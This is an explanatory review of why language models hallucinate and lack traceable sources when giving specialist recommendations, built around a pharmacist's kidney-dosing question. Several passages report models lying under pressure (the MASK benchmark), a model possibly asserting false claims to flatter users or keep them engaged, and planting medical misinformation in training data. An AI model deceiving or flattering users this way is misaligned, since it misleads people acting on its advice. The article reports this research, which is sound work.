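# Hallucination and missing sources in language-model recommendations for specialised work

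## Language models, specialist recommendations and hallucination

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people now ask them for recommendations in medicine, law, programming and other fields where they used to consult a professional or a reference book. Many of the answers are good, but some are false, and the false ones usually read as well as the true ones. A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement by a model.

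A separate problem is that a language model cannot reliably name the training documents behind a recommendation. A professional can usually point to a guideline, a statute or a manual, but a language model learns from an enormous body of text without keeping a record of what it learned from each document. It may well cite a document, but the document it cites, the documents that shaped its answer and the documents that would support the answer can all be different.

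Both problems matter most in specialised work. Suppose a hospital pharmacist has a patient with kidney failure who needs a drug the hospital seldom uses. Healthy kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, so the usual dose may build up to a harmful level in this patient, but reducing the dose too much may leave the illness untreated. The pharmacist asks a language model how to adjust the dose. The model replies with two confident paragraphs that recommend a smaller dose and a longer gap between doses, and refer the pharmacist to a specific journal article.

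Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) scored chatbot answers about dosing for older patients in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*. Overdosing causes preventable drug reactions in these patients, especially when their kidneys work poorly. Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) reported inaccurate and inconsistent dosing advice for patients with kidney impairment in *User Beware*, a case series.

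### How a model comes to recommend something

Training starts with *pretraining*. Developers collect a vast amount of text, and the model predicts it one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that follows, its penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the penalty. A very large number of these steps produces a *base model*.

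The penalty depends only on which token comes next in the text, not on whether the text is true. This hardly matters for spelling, grammar or the capital of France, because the right continuation appears so often that it is also the likely one. It matters more for the pharmacist's drug. A base model's training text will have included many sentences advising a lower dose in kidney failure, so the model can fluently complete a similar sentence about this drug whether or not that text included one.

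Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, say that next-word prediction optimises plausibility rather than correctness. They asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. All three wrong answers were plausible, and none of the chatbots declined to answer.

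A base model continues text, so developers train it further to make it an adviser. They show it examples of good answers, and then people, or other models working from written guidelines, compare alternative answers to the same question. The developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. The best-known version of this is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. At this stage the model learns to treat the question as a request, give an organised reply and recommend a course of action, as a consultant would. An earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), points to evidence that such methods also reduce conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. However, the preferences depend on what the rater knows. A rater with no training in pharmacy can easily see whether a dosing answer is clear and courteous, but has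 much more trouble judging whether it is right.

The model can answer the pharmacist's question from *parametric knowledge*, meaning what it can state from its trained weights alone, without consulting any document. Alternatively, the system can use *retrieval*, in which it turns the question into a search, fetches pages from the web or a database, and gives the model their text along with the question. The model still predicts its answer token by token, but now uses the fetched text as well.

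In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) describe retrieval as a change in the information available to the model. This explains both why retrieval helps so much with recorded facts and why its help is limited. Even with perfect retrieval, they note, a model may misread the document or fail to resolve a conflict between the document and its own weights. A system could find the manufacturer's dosing table for the pharmacist and still mistakenly take the figure from the row for moderate kidney impairment.

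### A false statement, or an unsupported one

Researchers use two definitions of hallucination, which classify some of the cases that matter most to professionals differently. In the history Liu and colleagues give, the term entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the original document did not support, even a true one. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, many researchers started to compare the output with the world instead. Kalai and colleagues, for example, define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood.

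Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, keep the older idea of support. They define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input, and treat correctness about the world as a separate property, "factuality". They mainly argue that judging factuality takes an outside authority, which can be hard to find and open to dispute, whereas consistency concerns the model and the material it had. They add that the remedies differ, because declining to answer prevents a hallucination without teaching the model anything, while supplying a document adds knowledge. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also relies on this distinction to choose its tests.

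Outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models trained on it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, share the aim but object that a model may have learned from some other text, so conflicting with Wikipedia does not prove that an answer conflicts with the training data. They require models to cite and quote their sources, and then check the citations. This is a workable test of whether support exists, but weaker evidence of what the model learned from, since a model can cite a good article that did not contribute to its answer.

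The choice of definition can change a measured error rate severalfold. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had a language model write clinical notes from 100 anonymised conversations between physicians and patients. A second model, acting as judge, marked every claim that the conversation did not explicitly contain as hallucinated, which gave a rate of 35.2 percent. When the researchers told the judge to accept paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences, and gave it reference material on medical terms, the rate for the same notes fell to 9.1 percent, against 10.4 percent for human annotators. Much of the difference came from ordinary clinical work, such as writing down a probable stomach ulcer when the patient had described the symptoms but nobody had named it. The literal standard is clearly unsuitable in a field where professionals are expected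 to infer. However, the researchers work for Augnito, a vendor with an interest in low rates, and similar averages do not prove that the judge and the humans objected to the same claims.

Research papers are often unclear about which definition of hallucination they use. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Some definitions are very broad. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include content that is factually wrong, contradicts itself or has no reliable basis.

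Kim and colleagues propose limiting the term "hallucination" to errors that a model states without expressing doubt. Responses such as "I don't know" or "I am not sure, but maybe" would then not count. Their reason is that a hedge prompts readers to check the answer, while a confident error gives them no such cue. Of the 24 people they surveyed who had written papers on hallucination, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish the two, and four said that their own work had done so.

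For someone about to act on advice, hallucination is better defined by whether the answer is true than by whether it agrees with the training data. A wrong dose is just as dangerous to the patient if it matches something in the training data. Whether the answer is supported also matters, but that is a separate question.

Both camps divide hallucinations into *intrinsic* and *extrinsic*. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt, including any documents in it. If the pharmacist pastes in the manufacturer's dosing table and the model reports a figure that is not in it, the error is intrinsic, and anyone can find it by comparing the two texts. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the outside world or the training data. If the model invents the figure when the prompt contains no table, the pharmacist has to search the literature to discover the error. Bang and colleagues define extrinsic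 hallucinations by the training data alone, in line with their general definition of hallucination.

Identifying a contradiction also requires some agreement about what counts as true. Liu and colleagues give the example of a prompt stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model that replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address contradicts the prompt but is right about the world. Whether it hallucinated depends on the *conflict policy*, their term for the rule for which authority takes precedence. Such conflicts are common in professional work. If a hospital protocol differs from a newer guideline, for example, an evaluator has to decide which one applies before calling the pharmacist's answer false.

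### Errors that come about in other ways

The definition of hallucination covers any plausible falsehood, whatever its cause. Distinguishing the causes is still useful because they require different remedies.

*Outdated information* was once correct. Bang and colleagues imagine a model whose training data end in September 2023. When a user asks it in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, its answer is Tokyo, although Paris has hosted them since. They do not call this a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. It is one under the plausible-falsehood definition, and the obvious remedy is to provide newer documents. An answer based on a dosing guideline that its publisher has since revised would mislead the pharmacist in the same way.

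A *repeated error* is one that was already in the training text. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s. Digitisation software had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. A translation error probably helped spread the phrase later, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. The researchers gave models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-2 did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Those models are now old, but any model that learns its training text correctly can repeat the errors in it.

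In *faulty reasoning*, a model starts from correct facts but makes a mistake in using them. It might state the right rule for the pharmacist's drug and then get the arithmetic wrong. Fan and colleagues do not count such mistakes as hallucinations, and give 1+1=3 as an example. In practice the boundary is blurred. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. They present this as an intrinsic hallucination because the prompt itself contains the word, but it could equally be called a counting error.

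Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the listener accept it as true. Because it is disputed whether models have beliefs in the human sense, the researchers treat the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions as its belief. They then put the model under pressure, for instance by asking it to write a press statement that would benefit from a falsehood, and compare its response with that belief. Across 27 models released up to early 2025, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

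A reader who sees only the answer cannot tell these causes apart. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence. It may have seen contrary evidence in training but agree with the user because later training rewarded agreement. Or it may make the claim to serve some objective, such as keeping the user engaged. Because the sentence is the same in each case, favouring one explanation over another requires outside evidence, such as a change in the model's behaviour when the incentives change.

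### Three hard cases

Suppose that the model gives the pharmacist the right adjustment but supports it with an article that does not exist. If only truth matters, the recommendation is sound, and the statement that the article reports it is a hallucination. Fan and colleagues score a claim and its reference together and count the claim as hallucinated if either the reference or the content fails, so they would count the correct advice as hallucinated. Kalai and colleagues count any response that contains a falsehood as an error, so they would fault the whole response. These methods count different units, and a published rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to responses, claims or claims with their references attached.

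The definitions differ more sharply over lucky guesses. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A model that guesses birthdays this way will occasionally be right. Under Fan and colleagues' definition, a correct guess is still a hallucination, because nothing supports it. Under Bang and colleagues' wording, it may not be, because a correct guess need not be *inconsistent* with anything in the training data.

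Asking a model the same question again can show whether its answer was a matter of luck. Kim and colleagues take a question that a model got wrong and put it in up to 30 equivalent phrasings, with varied instructions and settings. If the model answers any version correctly, they call the original error a *semantic illusion*; if it gives a confident error every time, they call it a *confabulation*. They reason that a correct answer to any phrasing shows that the fact was accessible in the model's weights. About ten paraphrases give nearly the same labels as 30. Yet for the median semantic-illusion question, one model answered only 17 percent of the paraphrases correctly and another only 13 percent, and when a question has few possible answers, some of those correct answers could be due to chance. The procedure also requires knowing the correct answer in advance. The pharmacist doesn't know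 it, so can learn from rephrasing only that the answers vary.

In the reverse case, a model faithfully repeats a false document. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and posted two sham research reports about it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the reports thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the paper was made up. By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. These statements were false and plausible, so they were hallucinations under the definition based on truth. Bang and colleagues exclude statements that any part of the training data supports, so under their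 definition a chatbot that had learned of the disease from the sham reports did not hallucinate. The same applies to a chatbot that retrieved the reports and repeated them accurately.

Kalai and colleagues observe that the two definitions agree about false statements if all the training data are true, since true documents cannot support a false claim. But real training data and the web that retrieval draws on both contain errors, so a supporting document is useful to the pharmacist only if it is reliable.

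### What makes a domain specialised

A *specialised domain* is a field whose facts are rare in general text and hard for most people to check, and in which errors have serious consequences. Fan and colleagues used similar criteria to choose their test questions. They looked for high-stakes fields with a lot of information that seldom appears in the data, and chose legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming.

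Their work also indicates how long checking takes. To validate the automatic judge, two postgraduate students assessed just over 120 claims in ten answers to research questions. This took them around ten hours, because they had to understand the cited papers before they could say whether the papers supported the claims. Few people who ask a chatbot for advice will spend an hour checking each answer, and most would not be able to do the checking.

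Specialisation varies within a field as well as between fields. Half of Fan and colleagues' research questions came from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30, and their programming questions ranged from Python, which millions of people use, to the far less common Elixir. In medicine, thousands of pages discuss how to give a common painkiller, and many readers would notice a mistake. But the pharmacist's question combines a rarely used drug with a failing organ, and there may be very few documents that answer it correctly.

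## Why rare specialist facts come out wrong

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will get some facts wrong even if every sentence in its training text is true. Their proof, which appeared in a preprint in September 2025 and then in *Nature* in April 2026, gives a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern. This minimum depends mostly on how many of those facts the training text states only once.

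### Writing is at least as hard as judging

The proof begins with an easier task than writing, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Suppose half the statements in a test come from the training text, which contains only valid statements, and the other half are random errors. Any language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. The model accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Its *misclassification rate* is the share of the test that it gets wrong.

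The model's error rate in writing turns out to be at least roughly twice its misclassification rate. Consider first the errors it accepts. Each possible error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model accepts it only if it would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Now consider the valid statements it rejects because it gives them too little probability. A *calibrated* model writes low-probability statements about as often as they occur in its training text. But far more of the possible low-probability statements are false than true, so most of what it writes at that level is false. In full, the result is

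err ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the model's error rate in writing, |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones.

Whatever makes statements hard to judge also makes them hard to write correctly. Spelling follows patterns that a good model learns, so a base model seldom misspells a word. Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues cite the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model could not reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of", because "She" is too far back. If "he" and "she" sentences are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong. A modern model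 handles that sentence easily, but no improvement in design would let it work out a stranger's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn.

### Arbitrary facts and the singleton rate

Birthdays are *arbitrary facts*. Someone who had memorised a million of them still could not work out the next person's. In the mathematical version, each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question.

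If the training text never answers such a question, nothing in the trained model depends on the answer, so Kalai and colleagues imagine picking the correct answer after training has finished. Any rule the model uses to judge the possible answers will then do no better on average than a coin toss. Its misclassification rate is therefore at least half the share of questions that the training text leaves unanswered, and doubling this gives an error rate at least as large as that share.

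We can estimate how much the training text leaves out from the text itself, using a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a collector catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the catch. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species is 20 in 100. A catch with many species caught only once suggests that plenty are still missing, while one in which every species appears several times is probably close to complete. The probability of meeting something new is called the *missing mass*.

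The *singleton rate* applies this estimate to facts. It is the share of training examples that state a fact found only once in the training data. Combining it with the previous result gives a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- err is the base model's error rate, with "I don't know" counted as a valid answer.
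- sr is the singleton rate, leaving out training examples that say "I don't know".
- min|E| is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest.
- N is the number of training examples, and ln N is its natural logarithm. The term containing N allows for the chance that the training sample is unrepresentative.
- δ is the difference between two shares: the share of the model's own answers to which it gives a high probability, and the share of training examples to which it does so. "High" here means above 1/min|E|.

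Suppose a model trains on 100 million examples with a singleton rate of 0.20, each question has 99 possible wrong answers, and the model is calibrated, so δ = 0. The second term is 2/99, or about 0.020. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, so the third term is 145.5/10,000, or about 0.015. The bound is 0.20 − 0.020 − 0.015, or about 0.165, so the model gives false answers at least 16.5 percent of the time.

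With less training data the allowance for chance takes over. Keeping everything else the same gives these results:

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | below zero |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.062 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.165 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.178 |

An error rate cannot be negative, so a bound below zero gives no information. In this example the bound rises above zero only at about 390,000 training examples, and with fewer than 8,000 it would be useless even if every fact were a singleton. A modern model's training text is easily large enough, but the text on a narrow specialty may not be. Someone who counted only the few thousand statements about dosing in kidney failure could not use the theorem to predict how often a model gets them wrong. Questions with few possible answers also lower the bound. If one question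 in the set is yes-or-no, min|E| is 1, the second term is 2, and the bound falls below zero for the whole set.

### What the bound does not prove

In the theorem, the singletons, which are facts that appear only once in the training data, indicate how many other facts are missing. The theorem doesn't imply that a model will get the singletons themselves wrong. To show that their minimum error rate is nearly as high as it could be, Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data, including those it saw once, and guesses evenly among the possible answers to everything else. In the worked example, this model would have an error rate of at most about 0.199, and all its errors would be on questions that the training data never answered.

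The bound also applies only to calibrated models. A base model should be close to calibrated. A large δ would mean that developers could lower the training penalty substantially by scaling the model's high probabilities up or down, and training would already have made such an easy improvement. Later training can change this, and Kalai and colleagues write that a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. A system that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and it escapes the bound because its δ is very large. Kalai and colleagues point out in the preprint that the same is true of a system that only copies out true documents from its training data. Neither is much use as an adviser, but a system that answers when it has good grounds and otherwise abstains would be useful. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable and attribute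 their persistence largely to tests that reward guessing.

Specialist knowledge is also only partly arbitrary. How far to reduce a drug's dose depends on how much of the drug the kidneys clear, so a model that has learned some pharmacology can do better than a random guess about a drug that rarely appears in its training data. The exact creatinine level at which a manufacturer changes its recommendation, or the name of the journal that reported a trial, is much more like a birthday, which can't be worked out from general knowledge. Going by the theorem, the pharmacist has most reason to doubt precise details like these.

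### Does rarity predict error?

The theorem concerns an idealised model. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested whether real models make more mistakes about rarer facts, using models whose training data were public. For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters (weights), answered about 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

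People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern, so questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell sharply where there had been many documents to delete, and hardly changed where there had been few, since the first model had done badly on those anyway. This is good evidence that the documents themselves affected accuracy. The document counts were rough, though. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

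Those models are now outdated, as is the researchers' projection that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts from memory, but the pattern has persisted. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, created training sets in which they controlled the singleton rate, which they call the monofact rate. They first used facts about films to train very simple models that predict each item from the one before. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent. They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies, and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer biographies appeared only once.

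If calibration forces a model to err, disturbing it should reduce the errors. Miao and Kearns tested this by repeating 5 percent of the biographies ten times towards the end of training, which made the model overconfident about them. In T5-Small, an older and very small model, hallucination fell by about 40 percent and accuracy on direct questions hardly changed. The benefit was unexpected because developers usually remove duplicates from training data. But the same treatment increased hallucination in two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Those models improved only when the repetition came early in training, and then by 8 to 10 percent. Repeating facts may also make a model bring them up when they are irrelevant. The experiments support the direction of the effect the theorem predicts more than its exact size, since most of the training sets, at 10,000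 examples, are too small for the bound above to be informative. Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original version of the theorem in 2024, reviewed the paper.

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, looked for the same pattern in commercial models. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked who wrote them. These models' training data are secret, so the researchers used citation counts as a sign of how often each paper appears there. In two large open collections of training text, papers with more citations tended to appear more often.

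They combined the model's list of authors with the true list for each answer and measured error as the share of names that appeared in only one. For papers with at most two citations, this error exceeded 98 percent in all three models. For the most cited papers, it was about 36 percent for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17 percent for Claude. The relationship held for each model in all eight fields. Every doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by roughly a third, with field, year, title length and number of authors held constant.

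These rates are higher than a user of a current assistant should expect. The prompt required a list of names and did not allow "I don't know" as an answer, the models could not search the web, and stronger models have since come out. Requiring a list led directly to some of the fabrication. For papers with a single author, the models gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were false. The steady relationship with citations is more informative than the rates.

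Zhong and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the same papers as multiple-choice questions, with the true author list among three lists from the same field. Even for papers with at most two citations, it scored 79 percent after a correction for lucky guesses. The researchers conclude that the model had usually learned who wrote the paper but could not recall it unprompted. If so, many of these errors are failures to retrieve facts the model had seen, whereas the theorem concerns facts it had not seen. This conclusion is uncertain because a model can sometimes pick the right list by matching names to the topic. When the researchers made a wrong list by substituting a real collaborator of the first author, the score dropped but stayed far above chance.

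Kalai and colleagues note that models have often got references wrong, even though most publications are publicised by their authors and few should appear only once in the training text. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model can therefore get a rare specialist fact wrong because the fact was never in its training text, or because it appeared there too seldom for the model to recall it reliably.

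### False and outdated training text

The cases so far assume that the training text is true, but even a few planted errors can have an effect. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001 percent of the tokens in The Pile, a popular open training set, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to make harmful medical errors. In one version, 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation led to 4.8 percent more harmful content, according to the paper as quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

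That is a modest increase, and the researchers planted the articles themselves. Perhaps more worryingly, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests for medical models, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the problem. Alber and colleagues had more success checking the models' output against a *knowledge graph*, a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. This caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content, though about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless.

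Rarity probably makes this problem worse. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most frequent medical terms in The Pile, while the names of specific medications are among the rarest. A handful of false articles would be a tiny share of the training data on high blood pressure, but could make up much of the data on the pharmacist's drug. The falsehoods need not be deliberate. *Generative AI and health misinformation* describes models that reproduce familiar myths about vaccines and cancer cures from their training data and add a scientific-sounding explanation, which makes the myths more persuasive.

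Outdated guidance is a subtler problem. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, list the rapid change of medical knowledge first among the difficulties medicine poses for language models. Newer training data help less than one might expect. When a publisher revises a dosing guideline, the old version may already have been copied into textbooks, lecture notes and hospital websites for ten years, while the revision exists in only a few copies. Unless the surrounding text makes the date clear, the model may still be more likely to produce the old dose.

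### Unfamiliar wording

A fact may also appear often enough in a model's training data, but in different words from the user's question. Hospital staff write in abbreviations. For example, "ESRD on HD MWF" means that a patient's kidneys have failed and that they have dialysis on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models* (2026) points out that privacy rules keep most patient records out of training data. A model therefore learns medicine largely from articles and websites, but may then receive questions in hospital shorthand. Kim, Jeong and colleagues also count specialist jargon among the causes of medical hallucination.

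It is hard to say how much clinical shorthand matters on its own. Kim, Gal and colleagues found that a model could answer one version of a question and fail most of its paraphrases, which shows that wording affects recall, but none of their paraphrases used clinical shorthand. Zhong and colleagues found that giving the prompt an emotional or authoritative tone made almost no difference to the link between citations and errors in DeepSeek-R1. A pharmacist who spells out the abbreviations removes one possible source of error, but the model may still get the fact wrong because it is rare.

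### Does training on specialist text help?

Developers can train a model on specialist text to try to supply the facts it lacks. They usually do this by *fine-tuning*, which means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, more focused set of examples. Fine-tuning can improve performance in a field. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 model that became about 20 percent more accurate on chip-design tasks after fine-tuning. However, that gain measures the model's skill at a set of tasks, which is different from whether it learned new facts.

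In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2, a Google model that has since been retired. They first asked the base model each question many times to find out which answers it already knew. They then fine-tuned copies on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as they learned them, they began to get other questions wrong. When the researchers stopped training early, before a copy trained only on unknown facts had learned many of them, it still correctly answered 95.6 percent of the questions the base model had reliably got right. When they continued until it had learned all the new facts, the figure fell to 55.8 percent.

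Stopping fine-tuning early avoids most of the damage, but only because the model then learns little new information. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that models acquire facts mainly in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches them to use the facts they already have. This is discouraging for a hospital that wants to add its own dosing rules to a model.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer open models and found a similar loss of about 15 percentage points. They reduced the loss to about two points using *self-distillation*, which penalises the model during fine-tuning whenever its predictions move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly as many new facts as without the penalty.

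Kaplan and colleagues then looked for the cause by teaching a model invented facts. When the new names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena" for a city, the model began to make mistakes about real cities. When the names were random strings of characters, it forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. This suggests that the new facts interfered with old ones that had similar names, rather than exceeding the model's capacity. The experiments did not test drugs, but many drug names share an ending with others of the same class, so a pharmacy would be a natural place to look for the same effect. The models were also small, with at most eight billion parameters.

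Finished medical models mostly do worse than general ones in comparisons of hallucination. In the tests by Kim, Jeong and colleagues, recent general models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 typically resisted hallucination well from the start, while medical models often started low. But the medical models included Meditron and Med-Alpaca, which date from 2023, so the gap may be due as much to their age as to their training. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports that a median of 76.6 percent of answers from general models were free of hallucination, compared with 51.3 percent from medical ones, even though the two groups did about equally well on ordinary performance measures. It attributes the difference to training on a narrow set of clinical text, which gives a model strong expectations that it follows when a case is ambiguous.

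*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) compares two pairs of similarly sized models, each with one medical and one general model, on questions about medical images. In both pairs, the general model did better on every type of image. However, one pair was Google's MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, which come from different developers and differ in much more than medical training.

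A fairer comparison is between MedGemma and Gemma, the general model from the same family. *MedMeta* (2026) had both write the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. When the models worked from memory, other language models judged MedGemma's conclusions significantly better. Neither the experts nor the judging models found a significant difference when both models had source material. Specialist training thus appears to help a model recall medical knowledge, but the benefit largely disappears once the model can read the relevant studies. *MedHallu* (2025) likewise found that general models, when given the relevant knowledge, could outperform medical ones at spotting false medical answers. For a question as unusual as the pharmacist's, finding the right document is likely to help more than choosing a medical model.

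## Why models guess when they could say they do not know

A model that lacks a fact can always abstain (decline to answer or say "I don't know") instead of inventing one. Later training could teach it when to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests on which developers compete discourage this.

### Why a guess beats a blank

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is better however small *p* is. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a stranger's birthday, where a guess of September 10 has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. They prove that abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes, because at least one possible answer must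 have some chance of being right.

Scoring by accuracy alone can rank the less reliable of two models higher. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini had the higher accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. If each error subtracted a point, o4-mini would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining almost entirely, and its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2 percent. Its lower accuracy in the first test was therefore due to abstaining, since it could answer at least as many questions correctly as o4-mini.

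Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. The credit is small because WildBench's ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a "fair" reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations. A reply that makes up a dose could therefore score higher than one that admits to not knowing it.

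It is harder to show that these tests cause models to guess. Kalai and colleagues suggest that they do so indirectly, because developers choose training data, methods and finished models by their test scores. That is plausible, but their experiments measure the incentive to guess, not how developers respond to it. Three of the four work or have worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in attributing guessing to the field's tests. There is some evidence from training itself. Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Song and colleagues, who warn that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse questions that have no answer. However, some developers have greatly reduced guessing in the past year while most tests still reward it, so developers can evidently resist the incentive.

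### Stating the cost of an error

School examiners have long discouraged guessing by taking marks off for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing this for language models and stating the penalty in the question, which they call an *open rubric*. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error cost *L* points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right earns on average

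p − (1 − p)L

by answering. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds some threshold *t* should therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t).

| Confidence threshold (t) | Penalty for an error | Average score if 80 percent sure | Average score if 60 percent sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
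| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −3.0 |

A model that is 80 percent confident should answer when an error loses one point or three, and abstain when it loses nine. Stating the penalty matters because the right amount of caution depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's load limit. With a stated penalty, a model can guess in a quiz but abstain when it is unsure of a load limit.

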